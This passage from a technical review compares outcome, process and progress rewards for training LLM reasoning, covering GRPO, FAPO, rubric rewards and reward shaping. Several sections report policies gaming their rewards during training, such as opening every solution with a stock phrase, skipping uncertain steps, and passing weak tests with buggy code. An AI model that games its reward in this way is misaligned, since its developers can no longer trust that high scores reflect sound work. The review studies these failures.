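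*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek's January 2026 revision of the full report keeps all three reasons in an appendix on unsuccessful attempts.

This is more an experienced team's testimony than evidence. In the appendix, DeepSeek gives no accuracy figures for its PRM experiments and warns that the failures do not show the approach can't work. The objection about reward hacking also applies to learned models that reward only the outcome, and in the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* the company rejects both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks. Most of these objections don't apply to an exact step checker such as Lean. DeepSeek later returned to a learned grader for mathematical proofs.

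Rewarding only results left R1-Zero with traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the successor meant for users, DeepSeek made the traces easier to follow by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, a small alignment tax in the terms used here.

Rewarding only the final result also requires a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. Even at 32 billion parameters, a model trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes scored 47.0% on the 2024 competition, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's solutions scored 72.6%. Imitation teaches a model every step of a solution, so this result favors step-level teaching for smaller models. But R1, which is much larger, had itself learned to reason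 largely through outcome rewards.

### Whether outcome training makes reasoning sounder

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a model rewarded only for correct final answers also learns to reason more soundly. Their proof requires a large group of sampled solutions, some right and some wrong. Its one substantive assumption is that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

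Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound one ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. The average reward is $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, as GRPO does, gives the average advantages:

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{unsound: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

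Whenever sound solutions reach the right answer more often than unsound ones ($\alpha > \beta$), sound solutions get a positive average advantage and unsound ones get a negative one, so training should favor sound reasoning on average. For example, suppose 30% of solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound solutions but only 20% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. The average advantage is then about +1.00 for sound solutions and −0.43 for unsound ones.

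These are averages, however. Every solution with a right answer gets +1.20 in this example, including the third that reach it through flawed reasoning. The closer $\beta$ gets to $\alpha$, the less training favours sound reasoning. If wrong reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer on some kind of problem, training will reinforce it, an exception Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem also covers only the problems used in training.

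To test the idea, they introduced a measure called CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace. The ordinary measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K also requires correct reasoning in that solution. If a model writes $G$ solutions to a problem and $D$ of them meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

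Pass@5 and CoT-Pass@5 can differ a lot. If four of ten solutions have the right answer but only one of those four is soundly reasoned, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

Other researchers had found that a base model, given enough attempts, solves as many problems as the same model after outcome training. Some concluded that the training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to test that conclusion. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with an outcome-trained version and saw the same pattern in Pass@K. But on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts, because the base model had often reached right answers through bad reasoning.

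The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve in a few tries. On Minerva, a set with many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately, but it rose slowly. After 180 training steps, nearly all the answers to the easier training problems were right, but a substantial fraction of the solutions were still flawed.

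An 8-billion-parameter model judged all this reasoning. The researchers had it assess each solution several times, tried strict and lenient rules for combining its verdicts, and checked some difficult cases by hand. The trained model kept its lead on the AIME under each rule. But the judge assessed completeness as well as accuracy, so it may have marked down a base model whose reasoning was correct but skipped steps. This is fairly good evidence that outcome training improved one model's reasoning on hard competition problems, but it doesn't show that step rewards would have improved it less.

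### How much step labels add in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, step labels don't let a model learn from far fewer examples than outcome labels do. They assume that each step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards. Someone who sees only the totals can then fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. This function can supply the step rewards for any training method that requires them.

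The fitted function might overrate one step and underrate the next by the same amount. These errors would cancel, so every total would still match, but a policy trained on these rewards could learn to take the overrated step and avoid the underrated one.

The proof deals with this by using situations that many solutions pass through. Imagine two routes into the same situation and two routes out, with all four combinations in the data. If the fitted totals are right for all four, the error on both routes in must be the same, and both routes out must cancel it exactly. A new policy can then combine the routes however it likes and the total will still be right. Situations where the errors vary a lot must be rare in the data, because otherwise the totals would not fit. As long as the new policy doesn't visit those situations much more often than the data did, its estimated reward stays close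 to the true one:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of the new policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average under the fitted step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of solutions in the data, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. With the same coverage, twice as many steps require at most about eight times as many solutions, a modest increase compared with the exponential growth that many researchers had feared.

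A language model's next step usually depends on the entire text so far, so two solutions that start differently never reach the same situation, and their parts can't be recombined. Jia and colleagues concede, in discussing a related training method, that covering the situations in this setting amounts to covering whole solutions. Coverage then deteriorates quickly. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens just 10% more likely than the old one did, the ratio of the whole sequence's new probability to its old one is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. The usual guarantees for step rewards depend on the same ratio, so the theory guarantees little for either kind of feedback, and this problem is no reason to prefer step labels.

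The theorem also covers only the number of examples needed. A training algorithm may still make much worse use of totals than of step labels, and Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms. The proof doesn't consider whether a step is sound, since it treats a step's true reward as its contribution to the total. Jia and colleagues separately prove that rewarding each step by how much better its expected outcome is than that of the policy's average next step leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding the raw chance of success after the step can lead to a worse policy.

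### The step rewards inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO already gives different credit to different parts of a solution, even when the only reward is for the answer. This happens because solutions in a group often begin with the same words. Each solution raises or lowers the probability of its opening according to its own advantage, and the effects of solutions with the same opening add up. The result is the same as giving that opening its own reward, equal to the average outcome of all the solutions that start with it.

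In the earlier example of two attempts that share a correct first half, the average outcome after the opening equals the group average, so the updates to the opening cancel out. The proof assumes one policy update per batch of solutions and equal weight for every token in the group. The original GRPO weighted tokens differently, but equal weighting is now the default in common training software.

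Shared openings are very common. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with six solutions per group, and all but 12 of 6,700 groups had overlap that would create such rewards. This condition is easy to meet, because two solutions need only share one more token than the rest of the group. The fraction of each solution that overlaps with another is more relevant, and it grew considerably during training as the policy's solutions became more alike.

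Their analysis also exposed a flaw in GRPO. In one example, six solutions earn rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The best solution shares its first three tokens with the two that earned 0. These three solutions average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so their shared opening gets an advantage of −0.22, which GRPO counts three times, once for each solution. Training therefore makes the start of the best solution less likely.

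The proposed fix divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it. On five mathematics tests, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. In the first setting, ordinary GRPO had lowered the model's accuracy from 51.8% to 48.4%, which makes the gain look larger. A smaller Llama model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other. Two of the five tests have 40 problems or fewer, so these averages are noisy.

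The proof describes what GRPO already does and adds no new information to training. Once a solution diverges from all the others in its group, every later token gets the same credit, which depends only on the final answer. When solutions share an opening, the hidden reward estimates how often that opening leads to a right answer, so an opening with a mistake that the policy usually repairs can score as well as a correct one.

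## The case for rewarding progress instead of correctness

The third view is that developers should reward a step for the progress it makes, even if the step is trivial or false. Suppose a policy is computing the cube root of 2,197 and writes "the root is 12". The line is false, but checking it gives 1,728, which is a little too small, so the policy tries 13 next and gets the right answer. A reward for progress may well encourage the false line, which a reward for soundness discourages.

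Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for this view in *Rewarding Progress*. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. They say step graders trained on automatic labels had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome reward models, and they thought these graders measured the wrong thing.

### Measuring progress

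From any partial solution $s$, a policy has some chance $V(s)$ of reaching the right answer. If it adds the step $a$, the chance becomes $Q(s,a)$. The step's progress, which reinforcement learning researchers call its advantage, is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V$ is the average of $Q$ over the steps the policy might write next, so a step with a positive advantage is better than the policy's average next step. The last column of the pencil table in the introduction lists these advantages. Researchers can estimate them by sampling completions, so nobody has to label steps.

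Earlier automatic graders had used $Q$ itself as the score. Setlur and colleagues show how this can fail in beam search, a method that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, from a different partial solution, raises it by 0.20, but ranking by $Q$ keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. If the two partial solutions start at 0.60 and 0.30, for instance, the steps end at 0.55 and 0.50, so the harmful step ranks higher only because it started from a better position. Adding half of the advantage to $Q$ reverses the order, giving 0.525 for the harmful step and 0.60 for the helpful one.

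### Choosing a prover

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second policy, which they call the prover. The reward for a step combines two quantities:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\mu$ is the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. The first term is the outcome reward, since $Q^{\pi}$ is the average outcome of solutions that continue from that step. The second term is the change in the prover's chance of success.

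The prover has to differ from the policy, because otherwise the second term adds nothing. With $\mu=\pi$, the average update at a partial solution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q^{\pi}+\alpha(Q^{\pi}-V^{\pi})\big] = (1+\alpha)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}$$

$V^{\pi}$ drops out because it is the same for every possible next step, and training cannot raise the probabilities of all those steps at once, since they must add up to one. The remaining update is the outcome-reward update multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which a higher learning rate would also produce. Good estimates of the policy's own advantage can make training less noisy, but they don't change which steps training favors on average.

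A prover that is too strong or too weak gives little or no signal. For example, a policy might succeed 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. If the prover is the same policy with four attempts, and succeeds when any of them is right, its chances of success are 34% and 76%, so the gap between the steps grows from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, its chances are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. A prover too weak to succeed after either step shows no gap.

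Setlur and colleagues prove that, given exact values and a small update, the policy improves by at least an amount proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The variance is large when the prover's chance of success depends strongly on which step the policy writes. The other term is negative when steps that help the prover tend to hurt the policy. The prover's overall strength doesn't appear in the formula, so a weak prover can improve a stronger policy.

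The first test of this idea was a toy task in which a small network had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five. Outcome reward alone was ineffective because the network almost never succeeded. With a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, but only provers of moderate strength helped.

### What the method gained

The team trained graders to predict progress and tested them with Google's Gemma models on real mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Beam search with these graders was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N selection with an ORM. It also used less computation, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the paper's abstract and 5 to 10 according to a later heading. Using the new grader only to rank finished solutions gained about 4% for the 9-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain came from searching step by step. Including progress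 also helped, since beam search on $Q$ alone needed about eight times as much computation. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

They then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models with the combined reward. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome reward alone, and training matched the outcome-only accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy overtook it early in training. The best values of $\alpha$ were 5 and 3, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in search, so progress had much more weight in training.

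The sixfold saving does not count the compute used to build the grader. For each policy, the team collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and sampled about 20 completions from each to estimate its value, or about six million completions in all. By comparison, the reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used 10,000 batches of 32. A developer can reuse a grader, but a comparison at equal total compute would look much less favorable.

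The training experiments also didn't include a policy rewarded for sound steps, so they show that this progress reward beat an outcome reward, but not that it would beat a good correctness reward.

Training failed when the team used the prover's $Q$ in place of its advantage $A$. The policy learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and training got stuck there. A capable prover still succeeds after that line, so the line has a high $Q$ but an advantage near zero. In one published sample, the policy rephrases a question about choosing a four-person committee from 25 people, writes down the correct formula and answers 104,005 instead of 12,650.

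### Reward shaping

The idea of paying for progress is older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. Their answer was to give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the difference whenever the system moves from $s$ to $s'$:

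$$F(s,s') = \beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount on later rewards, which is usually 1 for reasoning tasks. When we add up these extra rewards over a whole solution, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last potentials remain. If all finished solutions have potential zero, each solution to a problem gains the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. This works for any potential, however inaccurate.

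Progress adds up in the same way, as in the pencil example. For a problem $x$ with outcome $R$ (1 or 0), the total is $R - V^{\mu}(x)$. This is why rewarding advantages leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy serves as the prover, as Jia and colleagues proved. If a learned grader predicts the advantages, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the grader's root-mean-square error, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well its training data covers the new policy's steps.

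Two mistakes that cancel still cost a solution nothing in total, so this guarantee can't make a policy prefer sound reasoning.

The guarantee also doesn't quite cover the method in *Rewarding Progress*, which credits each step with its own progress but not that of later steps. If a step received credit for all the progress from there on, its bonus would be $R-V^{\mu}(s)$, the outcome reward minus a number that doesn't depend on the step, so on average the prover would again add nothing. The method can differ from outcome training only because it leaves out later progress, and the guarantee doesn't apply when that progress is left out.

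Suppose the prover is poor at algebra but good at trying cases, and has a 30% chance of solving some problem. After writing an equation, the policy has a 90% chance of solving it and the prover has a 20% chance. After listing cases, the policy has a 70% chance and the prover has a 50% chance. With $\alpha=3$, the equation gets a reward of $0.9-0.3=0.6$ and the list gets $0.7+0.6=1.3$. Training then favors listing cases, even though the policy is more likely to succeed after writing the equation.

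In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) tested the effect of rewarding each step only for its immediate gain, on a task whose best policy they could compute exactly. A model had to identify a hidden target and could first consult tools, each of which carried a penalty. The model learned to behave much like the best policy when rewarded for the outcome, but more like a planner that treats every tool call as the last when rewarded for each call's immediate gain. A step reward built from potentials kept it close to the best policy.

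The researchers then varied how much later progress counted towards a step's reward, from none to all. The model switched from short-sighted to far-sighted choices when that share was somewhere between 50% and 70% per step. Between 90% and 95%, the reward stopped favoring any wrong action on their test cases. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model also became short-sighted under the immediate reward when the tools came with written descriptions. These are small tasks with handmade graders, and Wu and colleagues say their results do not show robustness to a learned grader's errors.

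Other common changes to a reward break the guarantee too. If a developer pays for gains and ignores losses, the pencil solution with two canceling mistakes earns 0.90, while a flawless one earns 0.20. A policy could then profit by making mistakes and repairing them. The process version of GRPO subtracts the group's average step score from every step, so the amount subtracted grows with the number of steps and the total depends on length. (The Delta correction, a defense against reward hacking, also uses differences between neighboring steps.)

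### Later alternatives

Since 2024, researchers have continued to score steps but have disagreed about where the scores should come from. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another definition of a step's advantage, and notes that most training on problems with checkable answers still rewarded only the outcome. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) replaces learned graders and simulated completions with a program that can solve the task from any intermediate position. Such a program can check each action reliably, but it exists only for highly structured tasks.

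Setlur and colleagues see bonuses for good steps in failed attempts as a main advantage of their method, whereas Rezaei Ravari and colleagues designed theirs so that such bonuses cancel out across the wrong solutions to a problem. They disagree partly because they are scoring different things. Exact progress over a failed solution always adds up to $-V^{\mu}(x)$, so losses outweigh any gains along the way. Scores for how correct each step looks have no such limit, so a wrong solution with many plausible steps can get a high total.

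### When sound steps and useful steps differ

It matters whether a developer rewards soundness or usefulness, because graders can be good at one and mediocre at the other. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba found this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources. For the first, a model finished each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. For the second, a larger language model judged the steps. The third was PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human labels.

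The researchers used ProcessBench to test how well each grader found the first mistake in a solution. They also measured how often each grader picked a right answer from eight candidates. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a grader can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

| Step labels | Solutions in training | Finding mistakes (F1) | Right answers, best of 8 |
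|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| None (majority voting) | | | 66.2% |

The graders ranked in opposite order on the two tests. The grader trained on human labels used the least data and was by far the best at finding errors, but it was the worst at selecting answers, and no grader beat majority voting.

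Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that labels from simulated completions estimate whether a solution can still succeed, which is what matters for picking right answers. A grader trained to find mistakes may reject a solution that has a right answer but a flawed step, which counts as a failure in best-of-N selection. The best way to combine step scores also differed. For graders trained on completions, the score after the last step worked best, as one would expect from a running estimate of success. For the other two, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest worked better.

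However, the graders differ little in how often they select right answers. About two thirds of the one-point gap between completions and human labels comes from Minerva, one of the seven sets of problems. A comparison between two much larger graders from the same company is more convincing. The 72-billion-parameter PRM mentioned earlier was far better at finding mistakes than an ORM of the same size, scoring 78.3 on ProcessBench to the ORM's 38.9. Yet the PRM picked the right answer 69.3% of the time and the ORM 68.9%. With 64 candidates, on a slightly different set of tests, the ORM did better, at 60.5% to the PRM's 59.2%.

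A grader can still improve at both finding mistakes and picking right answers. The team trained another 7-billion-parameter grader only on solutions where the completions and the language model judge agreed on the location of the first mistake. It scored 73.5 at finding mistakes and picked right answers 67.6% of the time, better than majority voting.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar without a stronger judge. They found that labels from completions can be wrong because a model may fail to finish a hard problem from a correct step, or may repair a mistake and still reach the right answer. Part of their remedy was to divide the success rate after some steps by the model's success rate on the whole problem, with a maximum of 1. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time and still succeeds 25% of the time after a given step, the step's score rises from 0.25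 to 1. This measures progress as a ratio instead of a difference, and it made the labels better at identifying mistakes.

Their grader beat one trained on human labels at both finding mistakes (59.1 to 56.5) and picking answers (70.1% to 69.3%). In their tests, the human-label grader also beat majority voting, which scored 68.7%. They used four of Zhang and colleagues' seven problem sets, leaving out Minerva, and scored each solution by its weakest step. In Zhang and colleagues' results on those four sets, the human-label grader and majority voting were within 0.2 points of each other. Whether the human-label grader beats majority voting therefore seems to depend on the choice of tests and scoring rule.

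So the step reward that most improves answers may not reward sound reasoning. A developer who compares step rewards only by final accuracy could easily choose one that doesn't penalize mistakes the policy can repair, and the results wouldn't show it. It is still unclear how often this happens in training. The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues cover graders that choose among finished solutions. Setlur and colleagues did train policies, but did not report how many of the resulting solutions were sound.

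## Whether right answers from wrong reasoning hold a model back

An outcome reward gives a right answer from wrong reasoning as much credit as one from sound reasoning, and the three views differ on whether this hurts performance. If bad reasoning limits what a model can learn later, rewarding sound reasoning should produce more right answers. If the model outgrows the bad reasoning, or never relied on the reasoning it wrote, rewarding sound reasoning may only make the trace more readable.

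### Penalizing flawed positives

Uesato and colleagues had measured reasoning errors in models that were already trained. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, tracked "flawed positives", or right answers reached through flawed reasoning, during reinforcement learning. They first collected right answers from three models and had a 32-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning. It found flaws in 20% to 40% of cases. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards based only on final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers came from flawed reasoning throughout training.

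This seems to conflict with the theorem by Wen and colleagues that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning on average. One possible explanation is that flawed positives are most common on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose sound solutions to a problem reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 3% of the time. If only 1% of solutions are sound, 77% of the right answers are flawed positives. If half the solutions are sound, only 3% are. As a model improves, it produces fewer flawed positives on easier problems but starts to produce them on harder ones, so their overall share of right answers could stay level even as its reasoning on each problem gets better.

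In a first trial, the team gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers, −1. Accuracy on the AIME rose more slowly at first than with outcome training but ended clearly higher. The team concluded that flawed positives help early on, when the model has few other right answers to learn from, and hurt later.

Their method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), therefore gives a sound solution +1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so a reward of 0 encourages a flawed solution when the average is negative and discourages it when the average is positive. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight solutions.

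| Group | Mean reward | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.5 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Training makes the flawed solutions in the first group more likely, though less so than the sound one, and makes those in the second group less likely. The switch happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, without any change to the reward during training. An ordinary outcome reward would reinforce the flawed solutions in both groups, with advantages of +1.29 and +0.38.

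A separate model with 4 billion parameters detects the flaws. Ding and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning too, and worried that it would learn to label solutions as flawed without locating the flaw, so they subtracted a penalty for misplacing the first error. In a ten-step solution, being three steps off lowers a reward of 1 by 0.3. The trained detector had an F1 score of 89.4 on flawed positives, slightly above the 87.8 of the much larger model that had labeled its training data.

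The main test used a 32-billion-parameter policy. The last two columns give the share of right answers whose reasoning a language model judged flawed, for the three tests where the team measured it.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed, outcome reward | Flawed, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
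| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% | | |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% | | |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| Average | 51.0% | 54.8% | | |

Accuracy rose on every test, including programming, although the training problems were all mathematics. Training took less than 20% longer. People also checked 20 right answers per policy on each of the three tests and found fewer flaws under FAPO, but these samples are very small.

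A harsher penalty worked even better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 under the ordinary reward, 34.6 when a flawed positive earned +1/3, 36.8 when it earned 0, and 39.6 when it earned −1/3. (The paper's labels for these settings don't match its formula, so these rewards are calculated from the formula.) With −1/3, training starts to discourage flawed solutions once there are more than half as many sound solutions as wrong ones. The default setting may therefore start discouraging them too late.

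These results are good evidence that penalizing flawed positives can improve accuracy, but the penalty also adds training signal. Under the ordinary reward, the policy learns nothing from a group of eight right answers. If two are flawed, FAPO gives the sound ones +0.58 and the flawed ones −1.73. Some of the improvement may come from this extra signal and from the larger model that labeled the detector's data. The form of the penalty also matters. Rewarding the share of steps before the first detected error instead taught the policy to leave out uncertain steps, and its progress stalled.

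### Unsupported leaps to the answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied how a model gets from bad reasoning to a right answer. Four annotators read solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes, and the team sorted those with right answers but flawed reasoning into six types. One type, the "miracle step", is a sudden jump to the correct result. In one example, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the right answer, x = 73, on the next line.

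Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling some of the answers, so they had it answer without reasoning and checked whether the right answer was among its 64 most likely. It was for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had made a leap, compared with 63% for other flawed positives. If the model is recalling answers from its pretraining data, outcome training would reinforce that recall, which is useless on new problems. This would explain how flawed positives hold the model back, but the researchers point out that the link is only a correlation.

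Their remedy is to reward solutions using a rubric. For each problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric that has to accept any valid method. It gives points for reasoning visible in the written solution, such as checking a condition before using a formula or explaining how one line leads to the next. Gemini marks a set of sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce the marks. That smaller model then scores the policy's solutions during training, and the score divided by ten replaces the outcome reward. Each solution gets a single reward for its reasoning as a whole, so the reward doesn't show which step was wrong.

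The team trained the same base model on about 9,000 problems with each reward. Unsupported leaps fell from 175 under the outcome reward to 50 under the rubric reward. Cases where the model ignored a necessary condition fell from 232 to 113, and unproven assumptions fell from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer, more detailed solutions.

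Both changes appear in one problem, where a point moves six times under the same rule and the model must work backwards from its final position. The outcome-trained model counted parts of a move as whole moves, so it went back only two moves instead of six. It still got the right answer because every two moves return the point to where it was. The rubric-trained model found this pattern and used it correctly, but made a mistake in an unnecessary check at the end.

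These counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks. A policy trained to earn high marks may well produce more such solutions, so the counts could overstate the improvement.

The table gives the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds on the 2024 AIME, first counting every right answer and then only those with sound reasoning (the strict score). The figures for all right answers are calculated from the strict scores and the gaps that the researchers report.

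| Training reward | Right answer | Right answer with sound reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 57.9% | 26.7% | 31.2 points |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% | 21.3 points |

The rubric-trained model gained 26 points on the AIME under ordinary grading and 36 under strict grading. The AIME has only 30 problems, but the model also did better on three other tests, under both kinds of grading and for every number of attempts.

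A comparison with human judgments suggests that Gemini's strict grading didn't favor the policy trained on its own rubrics. Gemini rejected about 17% of the solutions that people considered sound, and the rate was nearly the same for both policies. It accepted only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, and 8 of those came from the outcome-trained policy. The ordinary scores don't depend on Gemini's grading.

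Less reinforcement of flawed positives is only one of several possible reasons accuracy improved. The rubrics also contain information about each problem from a much stronger model, and the researchers did not compare them with direct scoring by Gemini. In addition, the rubric reward gives partial credit to unfinished work, which helps on problems where every answer is wrong.

### Tasks where poor reasoning costs little

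In other experiments, bad reasoning had little effect on accuracy. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment, the policy with the most right answers had the fewest valid traces. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked into why this might happen. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 40 kinds of puzzles and reasoning tasks. They then measured whether the model's answer changed when they cut its trace short, and whether a second model could work out the same answer from the trace without seeing the question.

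The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17, even though training improved accuracy. On the tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer immediately scored about 5 points higher than one trained to reason first. Where either measure ended up high, the model that reasoned first scored 18 points higher. On some tasks the model's written reasoning didn't help its answer, so we wouldn't expect flaws in that reasoning to limit performance.

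Yu and colleagues also tried adding each measure to the reward. This made the traces more informative and gave them more influence on the answer, while accuracy stayed about the same. Neither measure tests soundness, since a clear and influential trace can still be wrong. But the result shows that a reward can make reasoning more useful to a reader without much effect on accuracy.

A similar problem arises in programming, where weak tests sometimes pass programs with bugs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set had real bugs. After 400 training steps, however, the model trained on the original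 tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests probably preserved existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. A buggy program that passes a weak test is a wrong result, so it differs somewhat from a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The training was also short and the model small. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding some bad work doesn't always do measurable damage.

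### Problems that stay unsolved

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studied problems that a model fails to learn even though it sometimes gets them right. The study started with hard problems, which a model solved less than 10% of the time, and called a problem unlearnable if the model produced right answers during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. Across three small models, between 17% and 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs.

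The reasoning behind right answers to these problems tended to be poor. In one case, the model had to find the volume of a region where no coordinate could be negative. It described the region as a square with some negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied by 1/8 without justification to get 32, the correct volume. Reasoning improved early in training on learnable problems but stayed poor on unlearnable ones.

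Rewarding bad reasoning may have kept the model from learning, but Chen and colleagues first tested several other explanations. Making sure that every group contained one right answer and seven wrong ones did not help. Neither did loosening the limits on each update, sampling 64 solutions at a time, or having the model imitate correct solutions from another model. When they had GPT-5 break the problems into smaller ones, the model learned to solve those but still couldn't solve the originals.

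They then compared the changes that each problem's right answers would make to the model's parameters. The changes for easy problems were similar to one another, while those for unlearnable problems had little in common with the rest, so progress on other problems did not carry over to them. They think the model represents the unlearnable problems badly from the start, and that this causes both the poor reasoning and the failure to learn. In models that were trained further on a large body of text before reinforcement learning, the changes for hard problems were more similar, which fits this explanation. But they did not show that this extra training made the unlearnable problems learnable.

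If they are right, the poor reasoning is mostly a symptom, and penalizing it would leave the underlying problem in place. The failure of imitation supports this, since better solutions alone were not enough. But they never tried a reward that penalized flawed positives on these problems, so such a reward might still help. Their findings are compatible with the FAPO results, which show higher average accuracy but not which problems the policy learned to solve.

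### Proofs and the graders that check them

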